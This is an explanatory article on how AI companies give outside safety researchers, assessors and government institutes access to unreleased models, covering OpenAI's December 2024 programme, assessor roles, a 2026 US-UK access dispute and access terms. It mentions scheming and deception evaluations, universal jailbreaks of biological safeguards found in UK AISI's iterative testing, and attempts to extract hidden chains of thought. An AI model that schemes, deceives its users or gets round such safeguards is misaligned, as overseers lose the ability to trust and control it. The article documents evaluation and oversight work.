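# Early access to unreleased AI models for outside safety researchers

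## What early access for safety researchers is

Early access for safety researchers means that an AI company lets outside researchers study a model before the public can use it. The models involved are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The aim is to learn what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold, while the company can still make changes. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, plus the filters and monitoring around it.

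In December 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened a programme of this kind, inviting safety researchers to apply for access to its next models. Researchers apply as members of the public and bring their own research questions. Such open applications are unusual. Most outside testing before release is done by third-party assessors such as METR and Apollo Research, which test a model under an agreement with its developer, or by government institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025, and older documents use those names.

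### From training to release

A developer first pre-trains a language model by training a neural network on a very large amount of text, and often images and audio. Post-training then makes the model useful to people by teaching it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. "Reasoning" models also learn to write out a chain of thought, which is the working before the answer. During both stages, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints.

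Which checkpoint testers get matters, because their findings may not hold for the version the developer launches. The *o3-mini System Card*, the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, covers a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, which has the same base model and some small improvements from further post-training. Red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, used the near-final checkpoint, as did the human participants in two persuasion tests. OpenAI judged that the findings still held for the launched version. That was probably reasonable for such a small change, but a developer has to make a similar judgement whenever training continues after testers have started.

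Outside testers can get access while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who tested GPT-4o in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested checkpoints still in development, one prompt and one reply at a time. Thirty tested checkpoints with early safeguards in the second phase, and 65 tested later versions with improved safeguards in the third. In the last phase, 65 people used the final candidates through the iPhone app, much as a customer would. OpenAI turned some of the findings into repeatable measurements and used others to generate training data.

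Testers who get access early can still influence the training, but they may spend weeks on faults that later training would have removed anyway. If they get access only at the end, they test something close to the real product, but the company has little time to act on any problems they find.

After training a model, a company often deploys it internally before release, and its own staff use it for their work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Outside researchers have only recently gained access at this stage. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and began hosting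 assessors inside the company, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress statement from February 2025, says the committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Outside testers can supply evidence for the decision but have no vote in it.

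After release, anybody with an account can test the model, and many people do. Early access is worth having because the company can still retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release.

### The invitation of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, which were not yet available to the public. He said selected outside researchers would get access first, for safety testing, VentureBeat reported that day. Applications opened immediately and closed on 10 January 2025, and applicants had to choose which of the two models they wanted.

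OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* justified the programme on the grounds that models were gaining capabilities quickly and testing methods had to keep up. OpenAI already had its own testers and several groups of outside ones, so it was looking to the wider field more for ideas than for more testers. It hoped to get "fresh perspectives", new evaluations and a better understanding of emerging risks.

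OpenAI's request invited two kinds of work, one of which was building robust evaluations. An evaluation is a repeatable test that produces a measurement, such as the share of tasks a model completes. Researchers could test for a capability that people already worried about or a new one, but OpenAI wanted each evaluation to come with a threat model, which explains how a particular capability or behaviour could lead to concrete harm. The request covered both capabilities, which are what a model is able to do, and propensities, which are what it is inclined to do. A model might be able to deceive its user but almost never do so, and a test of ability alone wouldn't show that.

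The other kind of work was the controlled demonstration of a high-risk capability. The researcher would show, under safe conditions, how a reasoning model could cause significant harm to individuals or public security without further protections. OpenAI asked for scenarios that were impossible with the models and tools already in wide use. If an older model can do the same thing, the demonstration may still be alarming, but it gives no particular reason to hold back the new model. To establish that a scenario meets this condition, a researcher has to run it on older models too and show that they fail.

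The two kinds of work also support different conclusions. A single successful demonstration shows that a model has a capability, at least with that researcher's prompts and tools. A failed attempt shows very little, since someone more skilled or patient might have succeeded. Researchers can use an evaluation to compare models, or versions of the same model, which they cannot do with a single demonstration. But an evaluation covers only the tasks its designer thought to include.

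OpenAI listed three pieces of existing research as examples:

- *Evaluating frontier AI R&D capabilities of language model agents against human experts* compares AI agents with people on AI research work. An agent here is a model that can take actions with software tools as well as produce text.
- *Scheming reasoning evaluations* tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an aim that its developers or users did not intend.
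- *AgentHarm* is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, for measuring how harmful agents built on language models are.

All of these examples look more like evaluations than demonstrations, so applicants had less guidance on demonstrations. The examples are also similar to what OpenAI's assessors were already doing. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) records that METR had tested o1, the predecessor of o3, on autonomy and AI research tasks, and that Apollo had tested it for scheming. An applicant could reasonably have read the examples as a request for more work of that standard on subjects that METR and Apollo had not covered.

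OpenAI added that the programme was "not a replacement for our formal safety testing or red teaming processes". For o3, its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list outside testers with assigned subjects. These included the US institute, which tested cyber and biological capabilities, and a firm named Pattern Labs, which tested the model's ability to evade detection, attack networks and exploit software flaws. The testers got early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Because their subjects were assigned, coverage of the main risks did not depend on who applied to the early access programme.

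Because the invited work was outside the formal process, OpenAI did not commit to waiting for it, and the announcement did not make release conditional on what the invited researchers found. A serious finding would affect the release only to the extent that it persuaded the people already responsible for that decision.

The phrase "early access" also covers programs with other purposes. A customer preview lets users try a product and comment on it, as in Google's Gemini App Trusted Tester Program, which Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes as a scheme for "power users". A restricted release to cyber defenders, such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gives vetted security teams a powerful model to find and fix software flaws, so they use the model for their work rather than study it. A bug bounty pays for types of flaws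 that the company has specified, so the company decides what participants look for. It is hard to tell these programs apart by their labels. For example, OpenAI's *Request access* offers a "research preview" of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to institutions that want to use it for biology.

### Forerunners

Some AI developers gave outsiders access to unreleased models before 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given selected researchers access for work on safety and social effects since 2022, before Claude was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

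The closest precedent for the December invitation is OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (19 September 2023). It too had an open application, which closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wanted experts in about two dozen fields, from chemistry and law to child safety, and did not require experience with AI. It paid members for their time, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and a member might contribute as little as five hours a year. Members might test an unreleased model or one already on the market. But OpenAI decided which members to call on and for what, so members had to wait for a project that needed their expertise.

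Specialist assessors had more freedom in their methods, but they did not always get access before release. METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o only after its text-only version was released; a LessWrong post about the system card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, labels their evaluations "post-deployment". On 29 August 2024, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US government's institute that also provided for work with its British counterpart, and both institutes tested a version of o1 before its release. The o1 system card of 5 December (OpenAI, 2024) mentions these tests but not their results.

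OpenAI issued the invitation fifteen days later. Its elements had precedents. The network had used an open call, the network and the institutes had both worked on unreleased models, and METR and Apollo had brought their own methods. The new part was the combination, which let a researcher with no existing tie to OpenAI propose a question and, if accepted, pursue it on an unreleased model.

### Later rounds and other companies

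OpenAI does not appear to have held a second open call, though it could have run a later round without announcing it. In July 2026 the programme's page still said that applications had closed on 10 January 2025, and it gave no later date. OpenAI's progress statement of February 2025 mentions the invitation as something the company did in December 2024. Its November 2025 account of external testing covers independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods and structured probing by subject experts. The account also lists red teaming and work with the government institutes, but it does not include an open application to study unreleased models.

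OpenAI has made at least one other open call to outside safety researchers since then, for a Safety Fellowship announced in April and set to run from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentoring, and must produce substantial research, such as a paper or dataset. They also get credits for OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, but no access to internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The fellowship pays for more of a researcher's time than early access does, but the lack of internal access would seem to rule out work on unreleased models.

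Anthropic separates its open programme for outside researchers from early access to unreleased models. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* explains that the ongoing programme normally gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits for work on safety and alignment. It excludes nonpublic models, which go to "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Anthropic says this is because it receives thousands of applications a month and wants to keep the free scheme sustainable. That is a fair reason not to give unreleased models to every applicant, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not run a small, selective round like OpenAI's.

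The closest thing Anthropic has offered is a bug bounty. In August 2024, four months before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited researchers to apply for early access to a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. A later round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, raised the top reward to $25,000 for attacks on an unreleased set of filters around the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In both rounds, the unreleased part was the protection around a model, and Anthropic set the task, so researchers could not use the bounty to study whether the next Claude would deceive its users.

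Google has also made open calls, but apparently none for safety research on an unreleased frontier model. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs* that researchers, engineers and companies could apply for early API access to a reasoning mode for use in science and engineering. Cyber defence teams can apply to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which runs background checks on applicant organisations. Outsiders do assess the safety of Google's models. Apollo Research, for instance, published findings on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, covering covert behaviour and the capacity to sabotage AI research, among other things. But Apollo is an established assessor, and independent researchers who want to study the next Gemini model have no similar application process.

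## Dividing the testing among staff, contracted assessors, governments and invited researchers

Four groups may test an OpenAI model before its release: the company's own staff, third-party assessors under contract, government institutes and, at least once, researchers invited through an open call. All of them write prompts, run agents and try to break safeguards, so their work can look similar from outside. They differ in who decides what to investigate and what happens if the findings are bad. Contracted assessors have three rows in the table because OpenAI uses them for three distinct jobs.

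| Group | Question it answers | Who sets the question | Usual access | Does release wait for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | Has the model reached a risk threshold, and are the safeguards good enough? | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework | The widest, from training onwards | Yes, if the model has reached the High threshold |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Do other methods give the same picture? | OpenAI and the assessor agree on a risk area; the assessor picks the method | Early checkpoints, sometimes with fewer safeguards | No public commitment to wait |
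| Methodology reviewers | Does OpenAI's evidence support its conclusions? | OpenAI | Descriptions and records of OpenAI's tests | No public commitment to wait |
| Subject experts | How much would the model help someone in practice? | OpenAI sets the task; the experts write the scenarios | Sometimes a version that refuses nothing | No public commitment to wait |
| Government institutes | Does the model endanger national security, and can attackers beat its safeguards? | The institute and the company, by voluntary agreement | Early versions, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Not by rule, though the US government has asked for limits on releases |
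| Invited researchers | What have the others missed? | The researcher, if OpenAI accepts the proposal | Use of an unreleased model | No |

### OpenAI's own tests

Internal testing must lead to a decision about the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for severe risks, High and Critical. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

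The rule for Critical models means somebody has to test during training, so an outsider who gets access three weeks before launch is too late to help with that testing. OpenAI already has to apply the rule because it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capability when the model launched in November 2026, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

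Not every test counts towards a threshold. For biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that bear on a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Informational results may worry the people who decide on release, but they have no set role in the decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case could help outside testers by giving them specific claims to challenge, but only if OpenAI lets them read it.

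OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the company's approach to its regulatory obligations, also includes external research and consultation with outside experts among the sources for an internal risk assessment. These details may have changed, because the published *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI changed its controls substantially in August 2026.

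### Three jobs for contracted assessors

Staff who design, run and interpret a test can easily confirm what they already believe. OpenAI gives this as one reason for paying outsiders, and in November 2025 it described three forms their work takes.

The first is independent evaluation, where an outside team applies its own methods to a risk area. For GPT-5, these areas included long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints and some of its own results so that they knew which improvements to look for. The assessor normally controls the method. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, while SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, decided how to test it.

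In a methodology review, assessors check OpenAI's own work. The company used this approach for gpt-oss, a model with open weights, which anybody can download and retrain. OpenAI staff retrained the model for harm to estimate the worst case and find out whether a malicious actor could get it to the High threshold in biology or cyber. They showed assessors their methods and results over several weeks, and the assessors' comments changed the final retraining procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

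OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the large AI companies could run such an experiment. That is a fair reason, but Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that reviewers who only read about a test cannot catch errors that show up when somebody runs it. The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, so the developers themselves recognise this limit.

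In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. Unlike red teamers, they estimate how useful the model is.

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment by purpose, and its categories match OpenAI's fairly well. Methodology reviews confirm the developer's work, independent evaluations check a conclusion using different methods, and expert probing supplies knowledge the developer lacks. A company that paid only for confirmation would learn whether it had run its tests properly, but much less about whether it had chosen the right ones. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may also need independent methods. GPT-6.2 Astra, rated Critical, is clearly in the second group, at least for cyber.

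Even for a model like that, OpenAI has not publicly bound itself to wait until an assessor has finished.

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the exercise and published their findings that August. A rival developer is unusually well equipped to do this testing because it has a large private stock of tests and employs people who have trained frontier models. But every model in the exercise was already on the market, so the findings could not affect a decision to release one. To do the same before release, each company would have to show its next product to a competitor, and neither seems likely to agree to that without strict limits.

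### What governments bring, and how they get access

A test for a dangerous capability should start from an account of how somebody would use it to cause harm. For the worst harms, a detailed account often depends on sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might attempt them. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) argues that governments should do some of the testing themselves partly because a state body can build such information into its tests. A company's biologists may know which steps in growing a virus most beginners fail at, but they are unlikely to know what an intelligence service has learned about a particular group's failed attempts.

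The developers broadly agree. The Frontier Model Forum sees particular value in outside assessment of classified subjects, where a company may lack both the data and the expertise. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much better the classified tests are, because the governments cannot publish the parts that would show it.

UK AISI, for example, tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped the institute build it, and Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), checked the design, Constantin reported. After OpenAI's models broke into the network, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. A government can act on a finding in this way even if the developer changes nothing.

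The institutes do not certify systems as safe. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluator to say with confidence that a system was safe.

CAISI and UK AISI get access through voluntary agreements with individual companies. OpenAI was among the first to sign with both, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). By September 2025, CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical, biological and other capabilities for more than a year. It also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, and later found security flaws in the released product. In December 2025, UK AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

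Either party can walk away from a voluntary agreement. In 2026 it became clear that a third party could also get in the way.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

Over the summer of 2026, the US government became more involved in deciding who could use new American models. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Within hours, Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

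Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies got the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reposted by ChinaTechNews). A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve companies' releases. It may not have issued formal approvals, but Anthropic had used the word "approved" three weeks earlier.

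In September the same policy extended to the British institute. Politico reported on the 24th that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before the models went to partners. Politico's sources were unnamed, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

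It is harder to establish whether the companies complied. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, announcing that only a set of US organisations could use the model while the company worked with the government to widen access. OpenAI declined to comment. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites press reports that UK AISI would not get access to the new models, but neither company confirmed this to Kelly.

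As written, the request only put the US first in the queue, but this could leave the second government with no early access if the US tests run until the company's launch date.

The restriction seems to have been brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded to the report.

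Later events fit the Telegraph's story. UK AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, Constantin reported, and the public launch followed four days later, on 17 November. The institute published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). These results do not contradict the September reports, because the tests took place a month after the reported reversal.

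UK AISI also ran GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models, on Zero Energy, but it is not established whether those runs came before or after the model's release. UK AISI had the model in some form by 28 September, when it published a separate evaluation of it in the middle of the dispute, but that may have been the public version. OpenAI probably cooperated with the Zero Energy runs whatever their date, because *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do.

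All the models in the December results came from OpenAI. UK AISI said it expected to test other developers' frontier models on the range in future.

### One risk through every layer: biological misuse

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Both raised the worry that someone with little training might use them to make a biological weapon. For that to happen, the model would have to contain enough relevant knowledge and convey it in a form a novice can use, and the safeguards would have to fail. The groups of testers concentrated on different conditions.

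OpenAI's staff had to judge all of it. They did not have definitive evidence that either system had reached the High threshold, but the company treated both as if they had, as a precaution. Much then depended on the safeguards, because the *Preparedness Framework* does not allow a High model to be released without adequate ones. OpenAI reports that the internal and external work on its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns.

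SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside benchmarks for GPT-5, measures knowledge with difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. Human experts average 21.6% on it. Because the questions stay fixed, the test is good for tracking progress from one model to the next. SecureBio found that by late 2026 an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. These scores exclude questions that a model refuses to answer, so they measure what it knows but give little indication of what a member of the public could get from it. A benchmark of this type also can't show whether a beginner would understand the answers or be able to act on them.

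Expert probing came closer to answering that question. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, trained further to answer any request, even a harmful one. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave detailed, step-by-step assistance and where it gave only summaries. This is richer evidence than a benchmark score, but the specialists had to imagine the novice, and people who already know a technique are often poor judges of what a beginner would find difficult. A study that gave real novices the model and a harmless laboratory task would answer the question more directly, although it would take far longer.

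From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could continue after an attack that would have gotten a real user banned.

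The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content. Several of the faults were unrelated to the model's knowledge. In some configurations, harmful material could pass in or out without triggering moderation, and the testers found this only because they attacked the complete product.

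Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker during development and lead to a ban. This is plausible, but it depends partly on the banning system, which OpenAI had switched off for the tests. An attacker who spread the work over many accounts might also set off fewer warnings on each. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

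OpenAI describes the institute's work as a continuing effort to improve the safeguards, and the institute was not working towards a verdict on either launch. ChatGPT Agent came out while the rounds of testing were still going on. Continuing after launch seems sensible for this type of testing, since attackers keep trying too. But "tested by UK AISI before release" can therefore describe a product that the institute had not finished testing.

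### What an invited researcher could add

With all this in place, a biologist who answered an open call could easily waste the opportunity. Running the Virology Capabilities Test again would mostly repeat SecureBio's work. UK AISI could read the monitors' chain of thought when it tried jailbreaks, so trying them through an ordinary interface would be a weaker version of the same test.

Repeating a developer's tests has some use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who do this often find errors in how the developer ran them, or find that small changes to the prompts alter the result. But the assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test. A contracted assessor is more likely to get those than someone given access for a single project.

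An invited researcher can contribute more by bringing something the other testers don't have, such as unpublished data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The model is very unlikely to have seen these answers during training, whereas it may have seen the answers to a test built from published papers. OpenAI designed this evaluation and the academics supplied the results, but a researcher with many unpublished experiments could both propose and design a similar test.

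Invited researchers can also help with subjects that the formal process covers thinly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control. It says its work on harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to run influence operations, is at an early stage. A psychologist with a good way to measure how a model changes people's beliefs would probably add more than another virologist.

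Short access periods rule out some of the best studies. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the launch. A team that has already built its tests can work at that speed. UK AISI notes that studies with human participants are slow to run and need careful design. A newcomer who wanted to compare novices with and without the model would therefore need to have the participants, the ethical approval and a harmless substitute task ready before access began.

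Test results also depend on which version of the model the tester receives. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused. When OpenAI disabled the separate biological classifiers, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. An invited researcher with access only to the protected version would have seen it refuse every request from the start and had no reason to report a problem.

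## Choosing the researchers and setting their access

Before testing begins, the company decides which outside researchers to admit, which version of the model they get, how much of its internals they can see and how long they have. These decisions heavily affect what the researchers can learn. For its December 2024 programme, OpenAI published its legal terms and the kinds of research it wanted, but almost nothing about how it made these choices.

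### Open call or private invitation

A company that invites testers privately can choose people whose work it already knows. An established assessor such as METR has tests ready and has dealt with the developer's security rules before, so it can start as soon as access opens. However, the company can only invite people it has heard of, and many of them will worry about the same risks as its own staff. An open call may turn up a question nobody at the company had considered. But staff have to read the applications and decide which strangers to trust with an unreleased model, and some applicants may mainly want to try it early.

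OpenAI took applications through an online form. According to VentureBeat, the company asked applicants for their research focus, their past experience, and links to their papers and the code they had shared on GitHub. Applicants also had to explain what they planned to use the model for.

These questions favour people who have already published and who can write the code to run thousands of prompts. That is reasonable when time is short, but a toxicologist or fraud investigator without that background might have a better idea for a test. OpenAI's earlier Red Teaming Network accepted people without AI experience, but OpenAI supplied the projects there. VentureBeat's list also has no question about how applicants would protect dangerous results. The list may be incomplete, but this would be an odd omission for a programme that invited demonstrations of serious harm.

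OpenAI planned to review applications as they arrived and start selecting people immediately, so some researchers could be accepted well before the deadline. On the form, OpenAI warned that o3 would not be available for several weeks, so anyone who wanted to begin soon had a reason to choose o3-mini, the weaker model.

OpenAI's announcement gave no selection criteria or number of places, and the company does not appear to have published either since, or a list of the people it chose. A team from Mondragon University and the University of Seville says it took part and tested o3-mini. Outsiders can't tell from one team what share of applicants OpenAI accepted, which subjects it preferred or whether it turned down its critics.

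There may be an innocent reason for the missing names. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), which apply to its API customers, bar the company from using a customer's name publicly without written approval. But that rule would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing the number of researchers, their fields or the criteria. It does publish criteria for GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. The application page lists the principles by which OpenAI judges requests, starting with whether the applying organisation does legitimate scientific research.

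### What the researchers agreed to

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) consist of a short introduction and four clauses, which add to the Business Terms.

The first clause limits use to safety research, so a participant could not, for example, use o3-mini to write software for an unrelated project. It also forbids researchers to share their access. This keeps an unreleased model from spreading through a university department, but it could hinder teams, because on a strict reading every colleague who queries the model needs OpenAI's permission.

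The second clause classes the access as a "Beta Service", which OpenAI may change, interrupt or cancel. The company may review prompts and the model's replies to enforce the terms, and it may withdraw any feature without notice. A change during an experiment can ruin a comparison, so a careful researcher would record the date and model version with every result and run the most important tests first. OpenAI can also withdraw access more freely than under the Business Terms, where it makes reasonable efforts to warn a customer and offers a chance to fix the problem. A researcher whose findings embarrass the company therefore has less protection than an ordinary customer, although there is no sign that OpenAI cut anybody off for that reason.

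OpenAI's review of prompts matters most to researchers with secret test questions, because its staff could read those questions. In its survey answers about o3 for the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI offered contracted assessors "zero data retention" on request where technically feasible, meaning that it would not keep their prompts and replies. The Early Access Terms contain no such offer.

The third clause bans four things:

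- distilling OpenAI's models, which means training another model to imitate them;
- extracting OpenAI's technology or intellectual property, or trying to;
- using outputs to train a model;
- infringing other people's intellectual property or privacy rights.

The ban on training is stricter than the usual rule. API customers may not use outputs to develop competing models, but the Business Terms let them train a classifier as long as they don't share it. The Early Access Terms have no such exception. A researcher who wanted to train a small detector on deceptive replies from o3-mini would apparently have needed special permission, even though the detector would be a safety tool and wouldn't threaten OpenAI's business.

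It is less clear what counts as trying to extract technology. For example, OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models from ordinary users. A researcher might well want to test whether a prompt could make o3-mini reveal its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI could plausibly treat that as either a useful security test or a breach.

Under the last clause, researchers do not have to give OpenAI feedback, but OpenAI may use any they give without restriction. This leaves researchers free to work independently, but it also means that a researcher who finds a serious fault has no duty under these terms to tell OpenAI before the launch.

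The Business Terms bar OpenAI from using customers' prompts and outputs to improve its services, but they don't protect feedback in this way. If a researcher sends in a complete set of test questions with the results, OpenAI may train on them, and the test would then be much less useful for evaluating the next model. It would be safer to describe the finding and attach only a few examples.

The terms include no free credits, and the Business Terms require customers to pay for their use, so it is unclear whether participants had to pay for their own tests. The terms also do not exempt people who deliberately ask for harmful material from OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI had asked for demonstrations of serious harm and presumably would not have punished people for providing them, but the researchers had to trust that it would not. The risk of punishment would be greater in a new round, because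 the Services Agreement that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to replace the Business Terms forbids customers to bypass safety mitigations, which on its face covers every jailbreak.

Researchers also bear more of the legal risk. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) count early access as a beta service. OpenAI offers beta services "as-is", without guaranteeing that a user's content will be secure or promising to cover legal claims.

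### Could participants publish?

Neither the Early Access Terms nor the Business Terms have their own publication clause, but the Business Terms incorporate OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*. In this policy, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API and asks researchers to report any safety or security issue immediately. In an older copy of the policy, OpenAI invites researchers to give advance notice of a publication but adds that this is "not required".

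Together, these documents seem to let a participant publish without OpenAI's approval once the model is public. The right to publish before the launch is more doubtful, because the Business Terms protect any information that the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, which could easily include the behaviour of an unreleased model. The protection ends when information becomes public through no fault of the recipient, so participants could probably publish most findings after the launch. Findings about an earlier checkpoint that OpenAI never released might still be confidential. A participant would be rash to rely on this reading without written confirmation from OpenAI.

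Contracted assessors work under tighter rules. Their agreements, which OpenAI excerpted in November 2025, require them to get written approval before publishing. Later API customers also have less freedom than the 2024 participants in one respect, because the Services Agreement bars either side from making public statements about the relationship without permission. Researchers in a new round might therefore need OpenAI's consent even to announce their admission.

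### Which version, and how much of it

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors a model that is ready for the public or intended to be. It gives deeper access when a test needs it. For GPT-5, assessors in cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access it gave any assessor was to a helpful-only model or a base model, which has not been through the training that teaches refusal. The Early Access Terms offered invited researchers "API access" and did not mention such versions.

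Which version of the model researchers need depends on what they are studying. Those testing whether the safeguards hold need the version customers will get, while those studying what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards need one that does not refuse. Research on whether the model tends to deceive its users should use a version close to the final one, because training a model to answer everything may change its behaviour in other ways.

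The main kinds of access compare as follows.

| Access | What the tester can do | What it helps detect | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send prompts and read replies, with safeguards on | Jailbreaks and faults that customers could encounter | Accounts, computing power and some support |
| Reduced safeguards | Use a helpful-only model or switch off filters | Dangerous abilities that refusals hide | Vetting testers who can now obtain harmful material |
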